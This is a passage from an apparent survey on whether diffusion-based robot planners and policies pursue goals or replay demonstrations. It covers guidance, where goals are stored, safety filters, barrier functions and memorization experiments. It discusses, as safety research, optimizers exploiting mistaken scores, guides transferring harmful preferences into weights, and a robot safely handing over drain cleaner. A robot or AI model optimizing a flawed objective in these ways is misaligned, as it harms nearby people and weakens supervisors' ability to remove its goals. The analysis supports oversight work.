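*Dream What I Can* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a planner that generates a series of images as subgoals. Its search commits to the best next subgoal and regenerates the rest, and it makes more progress on the task when given more computing time.

However, search helps only if the candidates lead to different outcomes and the score ranks the better ones higher. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined both conditions in Cosmos Policy, a world action model. They saved 48 moments from simulated household tasks, tried 16 candidate actions from each, and let the same policy finish the task. Choosing a candidate at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing with hindsight succeeded 79.2%. At 42 of the 48 moments, the choice made no difference to success.

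A robot must rely on a predicted score because it can't see the outcome before it acts. In a separate test on 24 tasks, Yuan and colleagues let the model choose among four candidates by its own estimate of their value. It succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% without a choice, a difference too small to establish a gain. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from planning on two difficult real-robot tasks, after extra training on 648 recorded runs to improve the model's predictions. A system that predicts outcomes and chooses among them may therefore still be a weak optimizer.

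### Changing the goal of a working robot

The prediction about changing the score also holds outside simulation. Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, ran a guided planner on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. When they added a reward for saving energy, the robot used 20% less battery charge on a long walk, moved more smoothly and took lower steps. With a different reward, it lowered its body from 25 to 18 centimeters. The training recordings included walking at both heights but never a transition between them. They made both changes without retraining the network.

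Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, steered a real humanoid with short, hand-written cost functions for following a joystick, reaching a waypoint and avoiding obstacles. In simulation, the joystick version succeeded in 80% of trials. *SWAP* (2026) sets goals for a humanoid by choosing among sampled motions, which avoids the unfamiliar motions that a gradient can produce. Liao and colleagues also found that the model often gets stuck in its current behavior if the desired skill is too different from what the robot is doing. Steering is therefore limited to motions the network can reach from familiar ones.

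*SearchDiffusion* (2026) separates the effect of the goal from the effect of guidance. It describes a robot that looks for an object in a partly unknown building, and compares eight variants that share the same network weights. With guidance on, adding a utility term that favors productive search raised the success rate from 82.2% to 95.6%. With guidance off, the same term made no clear difference (68.9% without it and 65.6% with it). Guidance helped partly by supplying valid paths, since with the utility term in place it cut failures for lack of any valid path from 26 to two.

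Policies that generate only actions are harder to redirect. Liao and colleagues point out that a goal usually concerns positions in the world, while the policy outputs joint commands, so a new task typically requires retraining. *OmniGuide* (2026) suggests that this obstacle can sometimes be overcome. It adds guides while a VLA denoises its actions, and does better than the unguided VLA on nine tasks with a real arm.

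Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, take another approach, in which a user sets the balance between several objectives at run time. They first train one planner on all the recordings, then make a copy for each objective and fine-tune it with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of trajectories in which one is better than the other. To make a plan, the program runs every copy and takes a weighted average of their noise estimates. The justification is

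$$\nabla \log p^*(\tau) = \sum_i w_i \nabla \log p_i^*(\tau), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here $p_i^*$ is the reference distribution exponentially tilted toward objective $i$. Its log-density is the reference log-density plus a multiple of reward $i$, up to a constant. Averaging these log-densities leaves the reference term unchanged and averages the rewards, so $p^*$ is the reference distribution tilted toward the mixed objective. As with a single guide, this is exact only for finished trajectories.

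In a simulated drone task, Li and colleagues put a weight of 0.1 on reward and 0.9 on safety. The drone had a safety cost of zero and a reward of 0.27. Ordinary imitation earned a reward of 0.62, but its safety cost was 3.48, and anything above 1 counts as unsafe. They found the weights by trying many combinations in the test environment, which would be risky with a real drone.

### Where the goal sits

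One objection is that people supplied all of these goals, so a guided planner has a goal only in the sense that a car's navigation system has a destination. Huang and colleagues wrote the energy reward, and they could have guided the same network with a reward for wasting energy. *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI* similarly suggests that text models may fit the idea of a "tool AI", which acts only at the direction of a human operator.

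The objection is right about where the goal came from. But while the goal is in place, the system searches for ways to raise the score, including ways the designer didn't think of, even if the score is mistaken. Whether anyone can remove the goal matters more to a supervisor than who wrote it, and that depends on whether the goal is in the guide, the conditioning input or the weights.

A goal is easiest to change when it is in the guide, where it can be replaced even between one plan and the next. But setting the guidance scale to zero may not stop the robot from acting. Diffuser's block-stacking arm built towers without a guide.

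The conditioning input can hold a maze destination, a desired return or a spoken instruction. Changing it is just as quick, but works well only for values similar to those in training. *RA-DP* (2025) argues that goals supplied through a trained input fail to generalize to unforeseen conditions, such as new combinations of objects. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of planners that take preference weights as an input. A maze destination is easier because it is another state in the plan, and the network has seen many of those. Removing the goal is also harder than with a guide. The Decision Diffuser learned to handle a blank input, but a network that has never seen one could respond unpredictably.

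If the goal is in the weights, changing it means retraining the network or loading a different one. The Go2 planner had goals in both its weights and its guides. Huang and colleagues ran it in simulation, kept the runs with the highest actual returns, and trained the network on them, emphasizing the better ones. On the real robot, the success rate on a 10-meter walk at half a meter per second rose from 20% to 100%. That training would still affect how the robot walks if someone removed every guide.

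Training can also move a goal from the guide into the policy. *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) starts with a guide that steers a simulated robot arm back toward familiar situations when it drifts. It then trains the policy on the successful guided runs, which raised success to between 1.3 and 7.7 times that of the original policy. The guide was useful here, but the same procedure would transfer a harmful preference in the guide if the runs still counted as successes, and deleting the guide afterward would not undo the training.

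TORA falls between these cases. Each objective is in the weights of its own copy of a shared original planner. A user can drop an objective by setting that copy's share of the mixture to zero, but whatever the original planner learned stays in all the copies. The objection that the goal belongs to the designer is therefore most convincing for a guide that someone can replace at will and least convincing for a network that has learned its goal in training.

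### How far ahead the planner looks

Even a capable optimizer can act only on consequences that affect its score. The Go2 planner generates 0.22 seconds of movement (11 steps at 50 steps per second). That is long enough to choose a more efficient stride, but too short to account for someone switching the robot off a minute later. The humanoid in *BeyondMimic* plans 16 steps ahead. Janner and colleagues used 32 steps for walking, 128 for block stacking and 384 for the largest maze.

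Short plans can make it hard to put goals in the right order. Jeon and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged robot up to 2,000 steps to visit four goals in order of priority, using a planner that covered 64 steps at a time. Their tree search scored 66.1 for reaching the goals and 33.8 for the order. They did not test longer plans, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the short ones.

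However, a planner can effectively look further ahead than the length of one plan. *ChronoForest* (2026) joins short plans in search trees and scores them with a learned estimate of how many steps remain to the goal. This estimate carries information about places far beyond the end of any one plan. To know how far ahead such a system effectively looks, a supervisor would have to examine what the guide was trained to predict as well as count the columns in the plan.

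## The view that safety depends on physical constraints, whatever the goal

Whether a planner imitates or optimizes may not matter much to someone standing next to the robot. Control engineers can prove that the robot's motion stays within stated limits, such as a minimum distance from people or a maximum force on contact. If the limits hold for every command the model could output, they hold whether it imitates faithfully, optimizes a mistaken reward or outputs nonsense. On this view, people can deploy the system without first settling whether it has a goal.

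### Braking outside the model

The view is strongest when a separate program enforces the limits between the model and the motors. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built such a program, known as a safety filter, for diffusion policies and VLAs. It turns each action chunk into a smooth, timed path and then repeats a short check while the robot moves:

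1. Measure where nearby people and objects are.
2. Compute everywhere they could get to in the next moments, allowing for sensor error and for the fastest they can move.
3. Compute the space the robot would sweep through if it followed its path a little further and then braked to a stop along that same path.
4. If the two regions don't overlap, or any contact would be gentle enough, continue. Otherwise, carry out the last braking maneuver that met this test.

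The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts with a verified way to stop, and it takes a step only if it will still have one afterward.

Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They took the types of limit from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. While sorting, the arm had to stop completely before any contact. In the feeding task, the energy of a contact could be at most 0.001 joules.

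Without the filter, the policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run included a violation. With the filter, there were no violations, and average task success was 80%, compared with 79% without the filter. "Unsafe" here means that too hard a collision was possible, not that one happened. Even so, the result weakens the idea that copying careful demonstrators is enough to make a robot safe near moving people.

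Braking along the path also keeps the robot in situations similar to those in the demonstrations. With a more conventional filter, which pushes the arm away from the person, the robot completed the sorting task in 43% of runs, compared with 80% with braking. The conventional filter often pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the policy had difficulty recovering. Römer and colleagues also left velocity out of the policy's input, so that a slow or stopped arm would not produce unfamiliar input.

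The filter also lets the robot brake for a person in the middle of an action chunk, when the policy uses no new camera images. In these experiments, the policy generated a new chunk about every 0.2 seconds, while one safety check took 0.2 milliseconds.

### Putting the limits into the plan

Braking cannot take a robot around a cart parked in its way. To get the robot around the cart safely, the plan itself must respect the limit. Engineers usually write this limit as a function $b(s)$ that is zero or positive in allowed states and negative elsewhere.

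The simplest method adds a penalty to the guide. If $c(\tau)$ measures how badly a plan violates the limits, the guide's gradient becomes $\nabla(\mathcal{J}(\tau) - \lambda c(\tau))$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the tilted distribution, this multiplies a violating plan's probability by $\exp(-\alpha\lambda c(\tau))$. That factor is never zero, so a high enough return can outweigh it. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, found that a penalty kept a simulated arm within its limits in 88% of runs, but succeeded in only 4% and 0% of runs in two mazes with forbidden areas.

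#### Barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the limit into a rule about speed. In ordinary control, the rule is

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, b,$$

with $\kappa$ a positive constant. The robot may approach the limit, but more and more slowly, and at the limit it may not go any further. If it starts in an allowed state and always obeys the rule, it never leaves the allowed region.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply this rule to denoising. A plan starts as noise, so many of its states violate the limit at first, and the rule has to pull them into the allowed region before denoising ends. Let $\nu_t$ be the rate at which denoising changes the planned state $s_t$. The basic version of SafeDiffuser requires

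$$\nabla b(s_t)\cdot \nu_t + \kappa\,\big(b(s_t) - \gamma\big) \ge 0$$

for every moment $t$ in the plan, where $\gamma$ is a small margin. At each denoising step, the program takes the change that the network proposes and finds the closest change that satisfies all the inequalities. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem.

For example, a robot on a line with a wall at $x = 1$ has $b(x) = 1 - x$. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the inequality becomes $\nu \le 0.99 - x$, so a planned position at 0.5 can move toward the wall at a rate of up to 0.49. The program leaves a rate of 0.3 proposed by the network unchanged, but cuts a proposed rate of 0.8 to 0.49.

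Now suppose noise has put the planned position at 3, beyond the wall. It must then move back at a rate of at least 2.01. After $r$ units of denoising time, the position is at most $0.99 + 2.01e^{-r}$, which drops below 1 once $r$ exceeds about 5.3. Without the margin, the position could keep approaching the wall from the wrong side and never cross it.

This inequality limits how a planned position may change during denoising. It does not describe the robot's motion, such as how fast the robot may approach a wall.

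The rule can also trap parts of a plan. Once a planned point is in the allowed region, it can't cross an obstacle to join its neighbors on the other side, so it may stick to the obstacle's edge and leave a gap in the route. In a maze test by Xiao and colleagues, every plan from the basic version had at least one trapped point. One variant relaxes the rule until the last few denoising steps, and another grows the obstacle to full size during denoising. With either variant, just under half of the plans had a trapped point.

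Xiao and colleagues found that the worst value of $b$ over 100 maze runs was −0.983 for Diffuser and 0.010 for the basic SafeDiffuser, whose task score was only slightly lower (1.519 against 1.598). Solving the quadratic program raised the time per denoising step from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds, so a plan with 256 steps took about 27 seconds. A shortcut formula that considers only the two limits closest to being violated cut this to 0.007 seconds per step.

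#### Projection

Projection replaces a forbidden plan with the nearest allowed one. If $S$ is the set of allowed plans, the projection of a plan $\tau$ is the plan $z$ in $S$ that minimizes $\lVert z - \tau\rVert^2$. Some planners project at every denoising step. Giaretta and colleagues object that the limits apply to the finished plan, and that a half-denoised plan need not satisfy them. Forcing it to satisfy them interferes with what the network has learned.

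Their planner, DiRecT, applies the limits to a prediction of the finished plan instead:

1. Run one ordinary denoising step to get a noisy plan $\bar\tau^{\,i-1}$.
2. Use the network to predict the clean plan $\hat\tau$ that it would lead to.
3. Find the allowed plan $z^*$ that minimizes $\lambda C(z) + w_i\lVert z - \hat\tau\rVert^2$, where $C$ is any extra cost, such as path length, and $w_i$ sets how closely to follow the prediction.
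4. Shift the noisy plan by a scaled version of that correction, to $\bar\tau^{\,i-1} + \sqrt{\bar a_{i-1}}\,(z^* - \hat\tau)$.

At the last step, the program returns $z^*$ itself, so the finished plan satisfies the limits if step 3 succeeded. Giaretta and colleagues call this a receding-horizon method because it looks ahead to the end of denoising, makes one correction and then looks ahead again. The horizon is measured in denoising steps, unlike in Diffuser's replanning loop, which runs as the robot moves.

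One test of DiRecT used a simulated arm that had to pass between six pillars. The demonstrations showed how to avoid the pillars, but the test made one pillar wider and added two walls. Diffuser reached the target in 96% of runs but stayed within the limits in only 6%. The basic SafeDiffuser stayed within them in 37%, projection of noisy plans in 77%, and DiRecT in all 100 runs. DiRecT also reached the target every time, but took 0.69 seconds to compute each plan, compared with 0.22 for Diffuser.

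#### Training the limits into the policy

The planning methods above add computation each time the robot plans, and they need to know where the obstacles are. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, move the constraint into the weights of a diffusion policy instead. Their target is another exponential tilt, with costs in place of return:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(s,a)\Big).$$

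Here $\mu$ is the original policy, and each $c_k$ is a cost for one type of unsafe behavior, such as poking an object with the gripper. The gradient of $\log\pi^*$ is the original policy's gradient minus the weighted gradients of the costs. PACT runs the policy, computes what a model with this corrected gradient would output for the actions the policy chose, and trains the network to match that output. It uses no demonstrations or task reward. Computing the costs requires exact object positions, which a simulator can supply during training, but the trained robot doesn't need the costs to act.

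Applying the full penalty at once made policies forget their tasks, so PACT raises it gradually, starting each round from the previous round's policy. In theory, the average KL divergence between consecutive policies is at most the increase in penalty strength multiplied by the range of the total cost.

Wu and colleagues tested PACT on seven simulated two-armed tasks. With PACT, the average share of π0.5's runs that satisfied every safety requirement rose from 37% to 62%, and its task success rose from 56% to 81%. An ordinary diffusion policy improved by similar amounts. π0.5 still broke a limit in 70% of block-stacking runs. Wu and colleagues say the method reduces risk but does not formally guarantee safety.

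These penalties work partly as a task reward, because they discourage misaligned grippers and badly aimed contacts, which also cause tasks to fail. This may explain the rise in task success. Tightening a limit after training means training the policy again, as does changing a goal stored in the weights.

### Safe plans that the robot cannot follow

A plan can satisfy every limit and still lead to a collision, because the robot may be unable to follow it. Giaretta and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with added forbidden areas. Each method made 100 plans, and a simple controller tried to steer a ball along each one without replanning.

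| Method | Safe plans | Safe runs | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no added limits | 0% | 0% | 0.3 s |
| Penalty in the guide | 4% | 4% | 3.6 s |
| Projection of noisy plans | 100% | 22% | 46 s |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 100% | 4% | 149 s |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 100% | 52% | 487 s |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 18 s |

Many of the failed plans avoided the forbidden areas by going through the walls of the maze. The test was harder than the one in the SafeDiffuser paper because Giaretta and colleagues also required the constrained plans to obey a linear model of the ball's motion, which they had fitted to nearly four million recorded steps. They adapted the rival methods to this setting themselves.

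The share of safe runs can also be misleading by itself, because a run can be safe without accomplishing much. In a narrower version of the maze, projecting noisy plans kept 78% of runs safe, but the method's task score was 0.16, against 1.62 for DiRecT.

Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, call the underlying problem "manifold rupture" and give a condition for it. During denoising, the network pulls a plan toward the data manifold, while a safety correction may push it away. Let $d$ be the plan's distance from the manifold, $F$ the part of the safety push that points directly away from it, and $C$ the strongest pull the network can exert. If

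$$d\,(F - C) > \tfrac{1}{2}R,$$

where $R$ bounds a term that comes from the random noise and the manifold's shape, then a small enough denoising step increases the expected squared distance. In other words, once the push is strong enough, the network can't undo it. A strong reward gradient can take a plan off the manifold too.

In a maze test by Yang and colleagues, the basic SafeDiffuser reached the goal without a collision in 36% of runs, compared with 52% for Diffuser, which had no protection. Wall collisions were more common with SafeDiffuser, at 40% versus 26%. Because SafeDiffuser optimized its plans up to the edge of the forbidden area, they cleared it by only 0.010. That left little room for error in following them, and the ball still entered the area in 23% of runs.

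Their alternative keeps safety corrections out of denoising altogether:

1. Sort the recorded states into groups and choose a typical state for each.
2. Link two groups if a recording goes from one to the other within a fixed number of steps.
3. Delete every group whose typical state violates a limit.
4. Search the remaining network for the best route, favoring short links that appear often in the data.
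5. Use a diffusion model to fill in the motion between each typical state and the next, with both ends fixed.

The diffusion model only has to generate short, familiar movements. This planner succeeded in 98% of runs and took about 1 second per plan, compared with 41 seconds for SafeDiffuser.

Yang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that a plan strays beyond its safety margin $\delta$:

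$$2M\exp\!\left(-\frac{2M\delta^2}{\sigma^2 H}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of segments, $H$ the length of the plan and $\sigma$ the size of the random errors. If $\delta^2$ equals $\sigma^2 H$, the limit falls from 27% with one segment to 0.3% with four. The proof assumes that errors in different segments are independent and behave like random walks pinned at both ends, which a neural network's errors need not do.

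The method is not yet suitable for robot arms that handle objects. It may group two similar arm positions together even though one gripper is empty and the other holds a glass, so the safe next moves are different.

### What each guarantee covers

The word "guarantee" means something different for each of these methods.

| Method | What the result covers | Model of the robot's motion | Main conditions |
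|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the guide | Nothing | None needed | None |
| SafeDiffuser | States in the finished plan | None needed | Differentiable limits and enough denoising steps |
| DiRecT | States in the finished plan | Optional, and fitted to data in the tests | The solver finds an allowed plan |
| PACT | Average cost during training | None written down; the policy learns from its own runs | Perfect training and exact gradients |
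| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | Probability that the plan strays too far | Transitions seen in recordings | Independent, random-walk errors |
| Braking filter | Executed motion | Known robot model | Bounded errors in sensing and tracking, and bounded speeds for people and objects |

Only the braking filter's guarantee extends to what the robot does, but the filter can't account for a person the sensors fail to detect. SafeDiffuser's result applies only to the planned moments. Xiao and colleagues leave the motion between them to a lower-level controller.

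DiRecT's condition can also fail in practice. Giaretta and colleagues used DiRecT to plan for 20 robots at once in an open space with a strict speed limit, and 76% of its plans satisfied all the constraints. That was still far better than projecting plans only after denoising, which produced almost no valid ones.

All of these results also depend on somebody having written down the right limit.

### Safe motion with the wrong object

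Suppose someone in a kitchen asks for water and the robot hands over a bottle of drain cleaner. The arm moves slowly, keeps clear of everyone's face and lets go gently. The braking filter would allow this because its limits apply to distance and energy, not to what is in the bottle. A policy fine-tuned on a flawed reward might do this every time without violating any physical limit.

Other harms depend on where an object is in relation to its surroundings. For example, carrying a full cup over a laptop is unsafe even if the arm touches nothing. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) points out that such states may not show up as occupied space, and that recognizing them requires understanding the scene and the object in the gripper. People also differ in what they will accept. According to *From Words to Safety* (2025), most existing methods enforce fixed limits such as collision avoidance,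 but failures around people often depend on context and changing preferences.

People who hold the constraint view can reply that constraints can also capture context. The system in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* lists unsafe spatial relations for each object in the scene, and can prevent the gripper from rotating or make it approach certain objects more carefully. The system in *From Words to Safety* converts a person's instructions into constraints by filling in predefined templates, locates the objects in 3D, and adjusts the robot's commands only as much as the constraints require.

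*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) comes closest to the drain cleaner case. Its filter works from camera images and a written constraint, without being told where the objects are. In one simulated task, the robot must avoid certain objects, such as the milk box and the wine bottle, but may bump into the others. In another, it must grasp colored blocks in a prescribed order. A rule about which bottle to pick up would have a similar form.

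This reply works for harms that someone can name in advance, but it loses some of the certainty that made the view attractive. If the vision system labels the wrong bottle as water, the filter will reliably enforce the wrong rule, and a proof about the arm's motion can't correct that mistake. A constraint that specifies which object to grasp, and in what order, is already most of a description of the task, so choosing the right constraints raises much the same problem as choosing the right goal.

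The view avoids this difficulty if it is narrowed to the claim that a filter outside the model can limit injuries from the robot's motion, whatever caused the motion. Other safeguards would then have to cover the robot's choice of object. The experiments by Römer and colleagues support this narrower claim well. The same filter worked with a diffusion policy and a flow-matching VLA without using any information about how either had been trained, although its contact limit had to be chosen to suit each task.

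## Do trained policies choose actions for their outcomes or repeat demonstrations?

A safety filter can limit the force of a collision without knowledge of why the robot moved, but it is harder to use such a filter to control which bottle the robot takes from a shelf. For that choice, it matters whether the policy reached for the bottle because of what would happen next or because demonstrators usually reached toward that part of the shelf. Rearranging the bottles would help distinguish these explanations, which otherwise predict the same movement.

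### Defining an agent and measuring a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a mouse in a maze can turn left or right to reach a piece of cheese. If someone rebuilt the maze so that the left-hand path led to the right-hand side, an agent would come to turn the other way, while a wind-up toy would keep turning the same way.

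Whether a robot policy would adapt if its actions had different effects depends on when the effects change. If they changed before training, RL would produce a different policy because different actions would earn the reward. Imitation training would also produce a different policy if the demonstrators adapted first, but the adaptation would come from them. After training, when the weights are fixed, either kind of policy can adapt only if it can sense the change and has learned how to respond. The dispute over imitation is mostly about changes that happen after training.

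The definition by Kenton and colleagues gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a quantity instead, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that an observer may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a utility function that represents the suspected goal, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
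2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random policy that achieves it. This keeps the prediction free of assumptions beyond the goal itself. For a single choice, such a policy takes action $d$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d])$, where $U$ is the utility and a larger $\beta$ means a more competent pursuer.
3. Find the $\beta$ that best predicts what the system actually does, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each action.
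4. Subtract the score that coin-flipping would have earned as a prediction.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 90% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 90% of the time, which requires $\beta = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. With two actions, the coin-flipping score is $\log\tfrac12$, so the result is

$$0.9\log 0.9 + 0.1\log 0.1 - \log\tfrac12 \approx -0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368 \text{ nats},$$

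where a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always succeeds scores 0.693, and one that turns at random scores zero. The score measures evidence. Ten choices by the 90% mouse would typically favor the goal hypothesis over coin-flipping by about 40 to 1.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility leaves the score unchanged, and that a system scores zero for any goal it can't influence. Oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.368, because its behavior is just as far from chance. They suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases.

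A two-entry table that replaces the mouse, turning left if the cheese is on the left and right if it is on the right, also scores the maximum of 0.693. The measure depends only on behavior, so it cannot distinguish a stored answer from one worked out on the spot when both lead to the same turns. Their turns differ if half of the trials include a visible switch that swaps the paths. The table ignores the switch and gets the cheese half the time, so the best-fitting $\beta$ and the score are both zero. A mouse that takes the switch into account still scores 0.693.

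A high score in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence that a robot chooses actions for their outcomes. The score also depends on the utility function. If the utility rewarded the arm for retracing a recorded motion, a policy that only replays recordings would score high in almost every situation.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) notes that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute in realistic settings. Xu and Rivera propose comparing how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, such as optimizing a reward placed on a few states and choosing actions at random. They tested this on small problems with ten states and four actions, on simple simulated games and on a language model. A robot that acts on camera images is a much harder case. Robotics researchers have mostly used a cruder version of the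 same idea. They change a scene so that repeating a demonstration no longer works, then watch what the robot does.

### Thirty cups and a lookup table

A typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations, usually until it fits them far better than it fits new examples. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this overfitting, which leads to poor results in most of machine learning, explains why the policies work well in robotics. According to the paper, the policy finds the training image most like the current one and recalls the actions that went with it.

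They trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one at each of 30 positions spread across a table, and left a square in the middle empty. Then they put the cup between the trained positions, slid it through the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. In other tests the cup stayed at a trained position while they added objects such as a hammer or a roll of tape, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

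To compare the results with the recordings, He and colleagues defined a similarity score,

$$S = 1 - \frac{D(\tau,\tau_1)}{D(\tau_1,\tau_2)},$$

where $\tau$ is the generated motion, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest recordings, and $D$ is the average distance between matching points. If the two recordings are 10 centimeters apart, a motion exactly between them scores 0.5, and one that stays within a centimeter of the nearer recording scores at least 0.9.

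In every test, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its recordings. For a cup between trained positions, it reproduced one of the four nearest recordings, whereas a policy that had learned how reaching depends on the cup's position should have produced a motion in between. With distracting objects or irrelevant pictures, it tended to reproduce one or two particular recordings. He and colleagues also found that the policy's motions stayed close to its training data in two simulated benchmarks.

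The in-between cups are the most informative test because the nearest recording is slightly wrong there, so a policy that chose motions for their results would have a reason to adjust. The pictures of pets are more striking but weaker evidence, because they replaced only the fixed camera's image and the wrist camera still gave the policy some information about the real scene. The score also measures only recall, not whether the grasp succeeded, and it would barely change if the policy corrected its motion by a few millimeters.

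He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table. A small network converts the camera images and the arm's pose into a short list of numbers, which the program stores for every moment of every demonstration. When the robot runs, the program finds the stored list most similar to the current one and executes the actions recorded at that moment. It can also flag images unlike those in the demonstrations. At the trained cup positions, the table and the diffusion policy both succeeded in every run. A simpler table that compared raw pixels retrieved the right recording every time but completed the task in only 63.3% of runs. The learned table took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and used less than a hundredth of the memory.

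This shows that a lookup table is sufficient for the task. It doesn't prove that the diffusion policy is one, although the similarity scores suggest that it is. A robot using a lookup table can also seem more purposeful than it is, because it looks up new actions every few moments and so can follow a moving cup by switching from one recording to another.

All these experiments used small datasets, and He and colleagues say they don't know whether the results extend to large ones. Their toy example, in which they trained diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star, suggests the results may not. A large model trained on few points reproduced the points it had seen, but with 100,000 training points it filled in the whole outline.

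A later version of the work, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares three policies trained on the same data. The diffusion policy memorized. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) interpolated between demonstrated motions but handled unfamiliar scenes poorly. GR00T, which had been pretrained extensively on other data, also interpolated and handled unfamiliar scenes well. He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behavior in those scenes more cautiously in their conference slides, as a mix of interpolation and memorization. Policies trained on small datasets therefore don't always memorize, and broad pretraining seems to reduce memorization.

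### What the denoising steps contribute

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow-matching policies, which denoise actions in steps, with regression policies, which output one action chunk directly. Both used the same networks. Across 28 benchmarks, flow matching led by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, which required high precision, such as hanging up a tool. Pan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies credited generative models with gains that came from better networks. The results are some evidence against seeing denoising as a kind of deliberation, in which a policy starts with many possible actions and gradually settles on a good one.

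A common explanation for those gains is that a diffusion policy can commit to one of several ways of doing a task, as in Chi and colleagues' example of the T-shaped block. Pan and colleagues put the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where left and right are equally good, and sampled many action chunks from the same observation, all of which went to the same side. In two other tasks, the sampled actions also formed a single cluster, and actions near its center did not lead to higher returns than the others.

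They also replaced the usual random draw with the average of 64 draws, which would have sent the arm into the block if the draws had been split between two routes. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block task and from 80% to 76% on the tool task. When they trained new policies on data from a demonstrator that always acted the same way in the same state, flow matching still beat regression on the tool task, 72% to 64%. Its lead had been larger with human data (78% to 58%), so variety in the demonstrations may explain part of the difference, but not all.

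Variety in a robot's behavior is also poor evidence that it is weighing alternatives. In a simulated kitchen where demonstrators did the chores in different orders, regression policies varied the order about as much as flow-matching policies did, even though regression policies use no randomness. Small differences in what the robot observed were enough to change the order.

Pan and colleagues then built policies that had some features of flow matching and lacked others.

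| Policy | Learns a distribution of actions | Noise during training | Several steps, each with a training target | Success on the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | No | No | Below flow matching |
| Noise only | No | Yes | No | About the same as regression |
| Steps only | No | No | Yes | Worse than regression |
| Two-step policy | No | Yes | Yes | About the same as flow matching |
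| Flow matching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best or nearly so |

The two-step policy first predicts an action chunk from the observation alone. It then multiplies that prediction by 0.9, feeds it back into the same network, and outputs a refined version. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(o,0,0) - a\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi(o,\,0.9a + 0.1z,\,0.9) - a\rVert^2\right],$$

where $o$ is the observation, $a$ the demonstrated action chunk and $z$ random noise. The last input to $\pi$ marks which step the network is on. The noise prepares the second step for errors in the first. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 this way on four sets of simulated tasks, it succeeded 92.7% of the time on average, against 92.5% with flow matching, and needed two runs of the network per decision instead of ten.

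Flow matching and the two-step policy showed their advantage over regression when Pan and colleagues nudged the robot slightly off the demonstrated path. Their actions there fit better with what the experts had done in nearby states, which Pan and colleagues call manifold adherence. The advantage did not come from copying the demonstrations more accurately, since all three had about the same error on held-out demonstrations. Pan and colleagues say that nobody has yet explained why refinement produces more manifold adherence than regression does.

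These results are evidence against the view that denoising is a form of deliberation. Denoising helps by pulling an action toward expert behavior, which doesn't require the policy to compare outcomes, and a second pass through the network provides nearly all of the benefit. But Pan and colleagues studied imitation, mostly on standard benchmarks, and left open whether the same holds for large-scale pretraining, fine-tuning on reward or planning over long horizons.

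### Skilled movement toward the wrong object

If memorization came only from small datasets, large pretrained VLAs should show little of it. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, after fine-tuning them on simulated household tasks. Some of the changes introduced in testing, such as rewording an instruction, left the correct movement the same. Others, such as swapping two objects' positions or asking for a new task, required a different movement. The table gives average success over four sets of ten tasks.

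| Model | Familiar task | Reworded instruction | Objects exchanged | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 27% | 26% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93% | 92% | 1% | 20% |

The new tasks were feasible. On one set, a hand-written program that knew the objects' exact positions completed 90 of 100 runs, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%.

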